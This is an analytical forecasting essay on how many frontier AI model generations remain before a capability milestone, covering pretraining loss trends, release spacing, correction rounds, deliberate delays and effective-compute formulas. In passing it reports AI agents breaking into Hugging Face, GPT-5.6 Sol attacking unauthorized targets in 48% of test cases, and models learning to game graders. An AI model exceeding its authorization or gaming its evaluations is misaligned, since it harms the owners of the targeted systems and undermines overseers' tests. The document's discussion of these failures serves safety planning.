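At the end of 2025, someone counting generations by loss would have said that OpenAI had been stuck for almost three years, while a count by capability would have shown two full generations. But the capability count would have given little warning that pretraining was about to improve again.

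Alignment researchers probably need different precautions for the two kinds of progress. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to game its graders, but researchers can watch that happen over many small rounds. A new base model brings many untested abilities at once. A forecast that gives a single count of generations mixes frequent, fairly gentle changes with rare, abrupt ones.

Developers may also reach a milestone without training another base model. If OpenAI could repeat the 22-point gain between GPT-4o and o3 on its current base model, it would reach an AECI of about 198. That is optimistic, since today's models, unlike those of 2024, have already learned to reason at length. At the slower rate Ivanov measured, the gain would be about 7 points a year. dprkay also notes that reinforcement learning already seems to take such a high share of training compute that developers may be unable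 to double it again.

### Did the slope change in 2026, or was it one step?

The number of base models remaining before loss reaches a given level depends on what happened in February 2026. On one reading, pretraining progress has sped up and will stay fast. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, see "remarkable acceleration" in the chart and call for urgent action to slow such advances. thezvi takes it as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably continue to accelerate.

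gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of short comments on the forum LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. It was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The kink in METR's plot falls at just about that date. OpenAI then had far more computing power than it had been able to use for pretraining, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw puts the gap between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra at five or six months, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four, so the schedule fits. gw does not insist that this is true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have discussed it.

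The count depends heavily on this choice. The next table shows how many new base models OpenAI would need to get from a loss of 0.76 to below 0.70, where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities, if it finished one model every six months.

| Assumption | Fall per year | Fall per six months | New base models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 slope lasts | 0.156 | 0.078 | 1 |
| OpenAI returns to its average rate since GPT-3.5 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 3 |
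| OpenAI returns to the slope METR fitted up to February 2026 | 0.022 | 0.011 | 6 |

The middle row best fits gw's reading. If two years of research went unused and then was applied all at once, the plateau understates OpenAI's underlying progress and the steep part overstates it. Loss fell by 0.23 in the 56 months from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or 0.049 a year. All three counts may be slightly too high, because the internal model on OpenAI's chart already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

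METR's fit doesn't show which reading is correct. It uses two joined straight lines, which can represent a change in slope but not a jump. If loss had stayed flat, dropped sharply over a few months and then gone flat again, the fit would show a steep line after the breakpoint until enough later models were released to flatten it.

The pattern within 2026 is hard to explain with a single step. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5 had fourteen months earlier. The first part of the "acceleration" therefore only brought loss back to about GPT-4.5's level, and most of the fall came afterwards, in at least one further base model. gw's account allows for this because it includes a few successive scale-ups, but these have to explain more of the fall than the backlog of research from Spud does.

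Anthropic's data help more, because an industry-wide cause, such as AI systems speeding up research, should produce a break at both companies, while a recovery from OpenAI's own stall should produce one only at OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR, after seeing Kaplan's curve, found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR attributes some of the difference to the period before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI's break combined a recovery from its own stall with a milder acceleration at both companies.

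dprkay reaches a similar mixture by a different route, using Anthropic's capability scores. They fit well with a substantial jump at Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first model in its largest class, followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, argues against a jump alone, but a jump with a change of slope remains possible.

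A mixture seems the most likely answer for OpenAI too. If so, 0.156 a year is a poor rate to extrapolate beyond one generation, and 0.022 a year is probably too low. The next one or two base models should make this clearer. A further fall of about 0.08 within six months would be hard to explain as leftover research, while a fall of 0.02 or 0.03 would fit gw's account well.

### Why the capability indices show no break in 2026

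So far, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows a trend break at the time of the sudden improvement in pretraining loss, though we would expect one if better pretraining makes models more capable. The ECI's trend did break upwards in 2024, but OpenAI's loss was flat then.

On 5 December 2026 three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a short research note, which Techkoll describes. They think models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens. A model that can plan, check its work and abandon a bad approach benefits much more from writing 50,000 tokens than one that loses track of the task after 2,000. Loss doesn't measure this skill, but models that have it score higher on the ECI and MCI because both let models write at length.

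Suppose a company's index score rises by 15 points every year. In 2025, all 15 points come from better use of long outputs. In 2026, a better base model contributes 10 points and better use of long outputs contributes the other 5. There would be a sharp break in loss between the two years but none in the index. The researchers suggest that the balance between these two sources has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

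METR says such notes get less review than its reports and do not necessarily represent its views. The explanation also requires a coincidence, because progress in using outputs had to slow down at about the time that pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount. This might happen because a company has limited compute and staff and may move both to whatever is working best. The limit that dprkay sees on the share of compute for reinforcement learning would push in the same direction. But the indices may also be too noisy to show a moderate break, or may tend towards straight lines because of how people choose the tests.

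An older result gives the explanation some support. Epoch AI looked for the speed-up of 2024 in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted that index best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If the METR researchers are right, the pattern should reverse in 2026, with OpenAI's models speeding up on tests that leave little room for long outputs but not on tests that allow them. No one seems to have checked this yet.

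### What if training never stops?

A more basic objection is that developers might stop producing separate models. A company could keep training one system indefinitely, adding new data and reinforcement learning tasks, and release an updated version to customers every week. The number of new models each year would then be zero or about fifty, depending on whether one counts systems or updates.

Some of the technical obstacles to this are already weakening. The learning rate is a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. In a common recipe, developers decide in advance how long a run will last and lower the learning rate towards zero by the end, so the run has a natural finish. In newer recipes, they hold the rate constant for most or all of the run, which lets them produce a usable model at many points, for example by averaging several saved checkpoints,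 and then continue training. Raschka has compared both kinds of recipe.

Even with continuous training, some progress would still come in steps. Developers usually have to start pretraining again when they change the tokenizer or the basic architecture, and new data centres add computing power in large blocks. OpenAI's loss figures suggest that new pretraining runs still produced the biggest changes in 2026. But much of the progress between these runs is already continuous, and a large enough change in method could make them rare.

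A count can still work if it counts completed rounds of training, testing and correction instead of new models. In each round, the developer trains the system to an untested level of capability, tests it for long enough to find its faults, and works out how to change the training method to correct them. The round is complete when the corrected method is in use. A patch that only blocks some of the system's outputs doesn't complete a round, because the system learns nothing from it.

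If training, testing and correction take T, E and C days, and D is now the number of days to the milestone, the number of completed rounds is

**R = floor(D / (T + E + C))**

R corresponds to N − 1, because the system that reaches the milestone comes after the last correction. For example, the end of 2027 is 390 days after 6 December 2026. If training takes six weeks, testing four and correction six, each round lasts 112 days, so there is time for three. These durations are only illustrative, but with them testing and correction would be the bottleneck. If continuous training cut the six weeks to two, R would rise to four. If training took no time, R would be five, because testing and correction would still need ten weeks. Releasing updates more often would not change R.

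Rounds may also overlap. A developer in a hurry starts training the next system before it has finished testing the last one, so the lessons from system 1 arrive too late for system 2 but in time for system 3. With four systems before the end of 2027, the final system would benefit from the lessons of systems 1 and 2 but not those of system 3. That would be two corrections instead of the three that a simple count would give.

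The amount of progress in each round also matters. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's largest models have recently improved by about 29 AECI points a year. At that rate, a 112-day round would raise capability by about 9 points and an 84-day round by nearly 7.

Developers could also decide in advance how much progress to allow in each round, as they in effect would under Pachocki's proposal. Companies would agree on a limit based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. Pachocki gives a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning as an example of what they might need to achieve first. Once they met the standard, they would set the next limit. Each limit would mark the end of a generation, even if capability rose smoothly, and the count would be the number of limits before the milestone.

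Loss would be a weak basis for such limits if used alone. Kaplan objects that developers can shift the figure by changing their training data or the format of the test, and that a cap on loss could push them towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Larsen and colleagues also think developers could game the measure. Their example is an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would give almost no probability to any fragment containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text would be very high and it would stay within the limit. They would still welcome a limit on loss, but prefer other ways of slowing development.

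Kaplan would rather track a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Any of these could be used to divide a continuous process into rounds. The main drawback is that outsiders can't count the rounds, because companies rarely announce when they have tested an internal system or what they changed as a result. Kaplan wants to place outside auditors inside AI companies to check measurements on unreleased models, and those auditors could also count the rounds.

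## How far apart are frontier generations?

Release dates are the best public evidence for S, the spacing in the formula, because companies rarely announce when they finish testing an internal system. Since 2023, new whole-number versions have typically come about twelve months apart at any one developer, and frontier releases of all kinds two to three months apart. New base models fall in between, probably about six months apart in 2026.

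### Spacings since 2023

Version numbers are the easiest to date. The gaps below are in average months of 30.44 days.

| Developer | First release under each whole number | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 March 2023), GPT-5 (7 August 2025), GPT-6 (3 September 2026) | 28.8, 12.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 (14 March 2023), 2 (11 July 2023), 3 (4 March 2024), 4 (22 May 2025), 5 (9 June 2026) | 3.9, 7.8, 14.6, 12.6 |
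| Google | Gemini 1 (6 December 2023), 2 (11 December 2024), 3 (18 November 2025), 4 (30 September 2026) | 12.2, 11.2, 10.4 |

The median of these nine gaps is 12.2 months. The three that ended in 2026 were 10.4, 12.6 and 12.9 months, so twelve months is a reasonable estimate of the gap between generations under this definition. But yearly marketing plans may explain the regularity as much as training does.

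Counting base models requires two lists, as in the earlier tally of five to ten at each company. The short list includes only models with good evidence of a new base, and the long list adds the doubtful cases. On the short list, OpenAI's fifth base model dates from GPT-6.2 Astra. For Anthropic, both lists start with Claude 1 and leave out Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which are smaller siblings of Fable models from the same months.

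"Any frontier release" in the next table covers 14 models from OpenAI, 16 from Anthropic and six from Google (Gemini 1.0 to 3.1 Pro). Every gap is between two models from the same company. For o1, the calculation uses 5 December 2024, when OpenAI released it in ChatGPT, rather than 17 December, when outside developers got access. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it uses 15 November 2026, which could be off by about a week.

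| Definition | OpenAI, median | Anthropic, median | Google, median | All gaps, median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole version number | 20.8 | 10.2 | 11.2 | 12.2 | 3.9–28.8 |
| New base model, short list | 10.4 | 9.4 | – | 10.4 | 3.5–21.6 |
| New base model, long list | 2.5 | 4.6 | – | 4.4 | 0.9–14.0 |
| Any frontier release | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.9–14.0 |

Six months is a compromise between the medians of the two lists of base models, 4.4 and 10.4 months. The evidence from 2026 supports it better than the earlier years do. gw puts OpenAI's last two big base models five or six months apart, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about seven months after Mythos Preview. Ten months is a better estimate for someone who trusts the short list and expects the pace of 2023–2025 to return.

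Three months is now too long an estimate of the gap between frontier releases. Among gaps that ended in 2026, the median for OpenAI and Anthropic together was 2.1 months. At that pace, a developer would release six more frontier models by the end of 2027, compared with four at three-month spacing. The three-month figure is still useful as a common standard, but if a generation means "the next model with a new name", the count is nearly 50% higher.

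Including cheaper models can also make the spacing look even shorter. OpenAI's list of releases shows four announcements of new GPT models between 3 September and 26 October 2026, or one every two and a half weeks, but only GPT-6 Astra was a new frontier model. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, offered nearly Astra's ability at a fifth of its price. That matters a great deal to customers, but researchers can learn little new from it about more capable systems.

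Setting *a*, the time since the last generation, to zero makes little difference here. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than a month before 6 December, and adding that month leaves the counts to the end of 2027 at 4, 2 and 1. The whole-number count also stays at 1 for all three companies, although *a* for that count is between two and six months.

### What limits the spacing

A new frontier model has to go through pretraining, post-training and testing. gw cites outside estimates that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months. Companies seldom publish how long the other stages take, but the gap between the releases of two models with almost the same loss gives a rough idea, since the developer probably didn't have to pretrain again. Claude 3.6 Sonnet came 4.1 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet another 4.1 months later. OpenAI's o3 came 4.3 months after o1.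 If post-training, testing and preparation for release took most of that time, a new model needed seven or eight months from the start of pretraining to release.

Models would also be that far apart if a company built them one at a time. But a company can start pretraining the next model while the current one is in post-training, and then the spacing depends on the longest stage instead of the total. Suppose pretraining takes 3.5 months, post-training 2.5 and testing one. Each model takes seven months, but a company that overlaps the stages can finish one every 3.5 months. The drawback, as with overlapping rounds of testing, is that some lessons have to wait for the model after next.

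Doing two pretraining runs at once could shorten the spacing further. gw's account of OpenAI's year includes a few scale-ups that may have overlapped. But parallel runs share the company's chips, so each gets less compute or takes longer. The long list of base models implies that OpenAI finished one for GPT-5.3 Codex and another for GPT-5.4 only 28 days later. That's possible, but the two models seem more likely to have shared a base.

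Three or four months is not a physical minimum either. For illustration, a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take 29 days, and more chips or better methods could shorten that. Developers run for longer when they want a better model than a month of computing would give them.

Testing and correction may be harder to speed up, because some faults appear only after people have used a model for a while, and someone then has to find the cause. OpenAI's work in the summer of 2026 is one example of how fast this can go. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by 3 September it had released GPT-6 Astra and a new test based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it exceeds its authorization. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked unauthorized targets in 48% of cases when it ran without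 production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

A new model passed the relevant test only two months after a serious failure, which suggests that a two- or three-month spacing doesn't rule out learning between models. But Astra also benefited from alignment work OpenAI had prepared long before the incident, so the company didn't find and fix the whole problem in eight weeks. A new model is also more likely to pass a test written around a known failure than other tests.

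### Why several developers don't mean more cycles

Counting all companies' releases together makes generations appear to come much faster. From 5 February to mid-November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least 13 frontier models, an average of one every three and a half weeks. At that pace, they would release 16 more by the end of 2027. Whole-number versions also cluster. Claude 5, GPT-6 and Gemini 4 all came out within 16 weeks, although each company had taken between ten and thirteen months to move up from its previous whole number.

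Those 16 models would not give any company 16 chances to correct its methods. To complete a cycle, a company has to find a fault, change its training and see whether the change worked on its next model. Another company's release can reveal a fault but can't show whether the first company's correction worked.

A rival's model released three weeks after another also comes too soon for its pretraining to use lessons from the first. If a model takes seven months to make, the rival's was already in post-training or testing when the first came out, so its developer might only be able to adjust the last stage of post-training or add a safeguard. A lesson from Anthropic in June could inform the pretraining of an OpenAI model released the following winter, and of an Anthropic model released at about the same time.

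The pooled figure suits some other purposes. A government office that has to test every frontier model needs enough staff to test one every three or four weeks. The pooled figure is also useful for estimating how soon *some* company will cross a threshold, but that company will have had N − 1 rehearsals, plus whatever it learned from the others.

### Release dates and completion dates

Researchers inside a company can use a model before the public can. A constant lag between completion and release wouldn't affect the measured spacing, because it would shift every date equally. It would only mean that the company was further into its current cycle than outsiders thought. A changing lag does affect it:

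**months between releases = months between completions + change in the lag**

If a company finishes two models six months apart, but holds back the first for one month and the second for three, the releases are eight months apart. An outsider who divides a forecast timeline by eight months will then count too few generations.

The lags seem to vary. OpenAI said when it announced GPT-6 Astra that the model had "already helped solve long-standing open problems" in mathematics, so it must have been running inside the company for some time. A limited set of organizations got access on the first day of the release, and paying customers got it over the following days.

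Anthropic's largest models are harder to date. Leaked drafts revealed Mythos in late March 2026. Selected organizations got Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss, on 9 June. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic withdrew it from every customer until 1 July. Researchers could reasonably date their first access to this base model to March, April, June or July, depending on where they worked.

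gw's figure of five or six months is itself an attempt to get behind the release dates. It runs from about March, gw's date for the model code-named Spud, to the work of an internal model that solved "NS", apparently the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that this was GPT-6.2 Astra or a model with the same pretraining. If so, the base model existed by August or September, two or three months before customers could use it. OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and by release dates the gap is nearly seven months.

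This also affects the pretraining trend Cotra and Denain measured, because their chart places OpenAI's models by release date. If OpenAI began in 2026 to release models sooner after finishing them, loss would appear to fall faster than the base models were improving. If it held them back for longer, the true acceleration was sharper than the chart shows.

Public release dates and internal dates may separate much further from now on. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It has had a stronger internal model since November. If the pause lasted a year, public release dates would show no new generations from Anthropic, though its staff might have worked with several.

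### Delaying training and delaying use

So far, the spacing between generations has depended on what developers could do. They can also choose to go slower, and Anthropic has started to do so in two ways.

One way to delay a generation is to start training later, as Anthropic did when it moved its next pretraining run from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will postpone the run further if necessary. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close and says no incident prompted the decision.

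It is unclear how much this adds to the spacing. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, Archimedes asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was going to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. The release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November is compatible with that. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, considers the slowdown real and costly, and points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The delay could be real and still add less than six weeks to the cycle if Anthropic would have spent some of that time on other stages anyway.

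The other method restricts how the company uses the finished model rather than restricting training. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that imposes a longer wait on all frontier companies, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project). The wait is meant to prevent AI models from building successors, which then build their own, without people understanding what is going on.

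During a waiting period, a company could still start its next training run the day after it finishes the last, with staff using the previous model. The wait lengthens the gap between generations only to the extent that the new model would have made staff faster. The rule restricts work on capabilities, so alignment researchers could presumably use the new model throughout the wait.

The AI Futures Project put these measures into its forecasting model:

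| Measure | Postpones SAR by | Postpones TED-AI by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The project estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay. The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues, so a run starting in January can use better methods than one starting in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Waiting periods cause more delay because they apply to every new model, and a small early slowdown also delays the tools for the next stage of research.

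These are all medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the 60–90 day wait also assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could try to stay below that threshold by making many small improvements, which would weaken the delay and raise the number of generations.

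### How a delay can lower the count

Slowing down seems as if it should leave more generations before the milestone, but it can easily leave fewer. Let a measure postpone the milestone by *p* months and lengthen the spacing by *d* months. Before rounding, the count changes from D / S to (D + *p*) / (S + *d*). It falls whenever

**p / D < d / S**

or in other words, whenever the measure postpones the milestone by a smaller percentage than it lengthens the spacing.

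Anthropic's pretraining delay is a simple case because it happens only once. A milestone at the end of 2027 is 12.8 months away. If the delay moves it to 12.9 months and every later model arrives six weeks (1.4 months) late, 11.5 months remain for the normal schedule. The counts at spacings of 3, 6 and 12 months then drop from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 1 and 0, although the milestone moves back by only two or three days. Rounding exaggerates the loss because the original counts were close to a threshold, but the delay clearly reduces the count. This applies to new base models, since Anthropic can still post-train the ones it has.

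For the longer waiting period, we use the middle of Amodei's range, 75 days or about 2.5 months. If SAR would otherwise arrive at the end of 2027 and the wait postpones it by two months, it would arrive 14.8 months from now. The number of generations remaining then depends on how much of the wait is added to the time between generations.

| Spacing without the wait | N without the wait | N if spacing is unchanged | N if spacing grows by 1.25 months | N if spacing grows by 2.5 months |
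|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the top right-hand case, researchers get 5.5 months with each generation instead of three, and two more months overall, but only two generations instead of four. The extra two months lengthen the original 12.8 by 16%, so the unrounded count falls if the spacing grows by more than 16%. That limit is about two extra weeks for a three-month spacing, four for six months and eight for twelve. A later milestone doesn't change the pattern much. If TED-AI were due at the end of 2028, postponing it by 4.25 months while adding the full 2.5 months to a three-month spacing would cut the count from 8 to 5.

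The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic. A company that needed 2.5 months longer for every model would progress more slowly, so its milestone would likely move by more than two months. The AI Futures Project estimated only the postponement, so it is uncertain what postponement would go with what increase in time per model. The middle columns seem closer to the effect of a restriction on use.

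The exchange could be worthwhile if researchers can't finish studying one model before the next is in training. They could then learn more from two generations of 5.5 months than from four of three months. But each step in capability would be twice as large, so people who worry mainly about sudden jumps might reasonably prefer the original schedule.

A slowdown can avoid this trade-off if it lengthens the time to the milestone and the time between generations by the same proportion. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development, though for reasons other than the number of generations. If such a cap halved the speed of everything, a milestone 12.8 months away would be 25.6 months away, and generations would be six months apart instead of three. There would still be four generations with steps of the same size, and researchers would have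 twice as long to study each one.

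## How is compute growth turned into a count?

Estimates of the spacing between generations rely mostly on release dates, which companies move for many reasons. A second method instead counts how many times effective compute (training compute times efficiency) will grow tenfold, or a hundredfold, before a milestone.

### The formula

Let Y be the number of years to the milestone. Suppose that training compute grows by a factor of c every year and efficiency by a factor of e. Effective compute then grows by a factor of c × e a year, which is log₁₀(c × e) orders of magnitude. If a generation is an *m*-fold increase, it takes up log₁₀(m) orders of magnitude, or 1 for a tenfold generation and 2 for a hundredfold one. The remaining count is

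**N = floor(Y × log₁₀(c × e) / log₁₀(m))**

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so c is 5. The group's reference page *Epoch AI* gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. For e, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the method behind the ECI.

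With c = 5 and e = 6, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, or 1.48 orders of magnitude. Over the 1.07 years from 6 December 2026 to the end of 2027, it grows by 1.58 orders of magnitude, or about 38-fold. That is one complete tenfold generation and no complete hundredfold ones. If c is 4 or 6 instead, the growth is 1.47 or 1.66 orders of magnitude and the counts stay the same.

Like the calendar formula, this one assumes the last generation has just ended. If effective compute has already grown by 0.42 orders of magnitude since then, which takes about three and a half months, the tenfold count rises to two.

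### Why the calendar gives higher counts

For the same date, the calendar method gave four, two or one generations. Most of the difference comes from the size of the step. We can turn any multiple into a spacing in months:

**S = 12 × log₁₀(m) / log₁₀(c × e)**

If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a generation defined as a tenfold increase takes 8.1 months. The same equation can also convert the calendar time between generations into growth in effective compute.

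| Generation | Growth in effective compute | Months | N to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 2.3× | 3 | 4 |
| Every 6 months | 5.5× | 6 | 2 |
| Tenfold | 10× | 8.1 | 1 |
| Every 12 months | 30× | 12 | 1 |
| Hundredfold | 100× | 16.2 | 0 |

Two people may therefore agree about how fast AI is improving even if one expects four more generations by the end of 2027 and the other expects none.

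The two methods also count different things, whatever the value of *m*. The calendar method counts finished models, however little each one improves on the last, while the compute method counts growth, even if no developer finishes a model near the threshold. Anthropic's next base model may be an example. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the pretraining run Anthropic postponed to January will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. He supposes that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶, and that methods developed since then triple what each operation achieves. If all of that is right, effective compute will rise fifteenfold, which is more than one tenfold generation, but researchers will get only one new base model to study.

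### The hundredfold convention

The habit of measuring generations in compute comes from OpenAI's early models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that OpenAI had historically increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole GPT number. People began to use the numbers as units, so a "GPT-6-sized" training run meant a run two such increases beyond GPT-4, whatever OpenAI eventually called the model.

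Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized counting orders of magnitude in 2024 with *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*. The advance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years and, in his comparison, had raised AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. He expected compute and algorithmic efficiency to each add about half an order of magnitude per year. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. He concluded that another jump of the same size was likely by 2027.

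In early 2025 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made a similar forecast with slightly different numbers. He assumed that training compute grew fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew twelvefold. GPT-4 had about 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2, and he called a model with 300,000 times that of GPT-4 "GPT-6". At twelvefold a year, a 300,000-fold increase takes log₁₀(300,000) / log₁₀(12) = 5.1 years. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives the spring of 2028, which is consistent with Todd's forecast of around 2028.

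Todd's unit differs from the original one. Two of his generations multiply *effective* compute by 300,000, or about 550 each, while two generations under the old convention multiply *raw* compute by 10,000. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a GPT-6 in the old sense would need about 2 × 10²⁹. Readers who see "GPT-6-sized" in a forecast from those years need to check which unit the writer meant.

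### How the convention broke down

GPT-5 was the first whole-numbered model to depart from the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that it would have needed about 10²⁷ operations in pretraining to stay on trend. Epoch AI found that OpenAI had very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, which was released less than six months earlier. GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's attempt at a traditional "GPT-5".

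Epoch AI attributes this to post-training having become a better use of compute. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made tripling the post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the much larger pretraining budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

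OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5. But post-training a large model well takes many experiments and a lot of specially prepared data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at coding. So it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model instead.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon make up most of the training compute, and tripling it would then nearly triple the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss during 2026 fits that prediction, though better data or algorithms could also have caused it.

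Even so, GPT-6 can't have returned to the old convention. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If each H100 sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the site would complete about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in four months. OpenAI would have needed more than 30 such sites to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in that time.

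GPT-5 looks much less odd when measured in effective compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, while the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. The gap between the two models is therefore 1.9 years of normal progress. At thirtyfold growth a year, that is about 660 times as much effective compute, close to Todd's 550. The two estimates agree partly because the sixfold efficiency figure comes from the same scale. Still, the agreement suggests that OpenAI's version numbers kept marking roughly equal steps in ability after they stopped marking equal steps in raw compute. Another step as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be a little over half complete by the end of 2027.

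### What Anthropic disclosed about compute

Outsiders have had to guess the training compute of most recent models. In December 2026, Kaplan revealed that most of that year's Claude models had used under 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to the passage that backslashN quotes, many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶.

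Nesov revised his own estimates in response. He had thought Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He now thinks 25,000 is more likely. He also lowered his estimate for the run due in January from 6 × 10²⁷ operations to 1.5 × 10²⁷, although he had assumed less precise, faster arithmetic for the higher figure.

Given the disclosure, c = 5 looks wrong for the models that matter most here. Epoch AI's trend covers the models that use the most compute, which are often not the most capable. Grok 4, the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, used roughly 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. But Epoch AI observed in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, which implies growth of at most 1.55-fold a year.

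An error in c tends to cancel against an error in e. Suppose a 2026 model is as capable as a model trained with 2023 methods and 10²⁸ operations would be. If outsiders believe the developer used 4 × 10²⁶ operations, they will infer that methods have become 25 times as efficient. If the developer really used 10²⁶, methods have actually become 100 times as efficient. Effective compute is 10²⁸ in both cases. Someone who lowers c because of Kaplan's disclosure should therefore raise e, and the count may not change. Lowering c to 1.55 while leaving e at 6 would be a mistake if the estimate of 6 relied on compute figures that were too high.

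Anthropic's training runs can be small even if it has plenty of chips. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at the speed assumed above. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, it costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers and for research, including the many experiments behind each improvement in method. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Much of the growth in a company's compute therefore appears in e instead of c in the formula. Anthropic could also quickly afford a far larger training run if it thought one worthwhile.

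### How fast does efficiency improve?

The most uncertain number in the formula is e. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure it directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of the recipes and texts, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and better models as much as using 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

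That is far below 6, but the experiments covered only pretraining with public methods, and the largest run used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶. Patel and Han warn that the split between data and models could be quite different at the frontier. Small models have little capacity and need carefully chosen text, whereas large ones can absorb almost anything useful. They also think better model designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, since many things break as runs grow, and small experiments can't detect that benefit.

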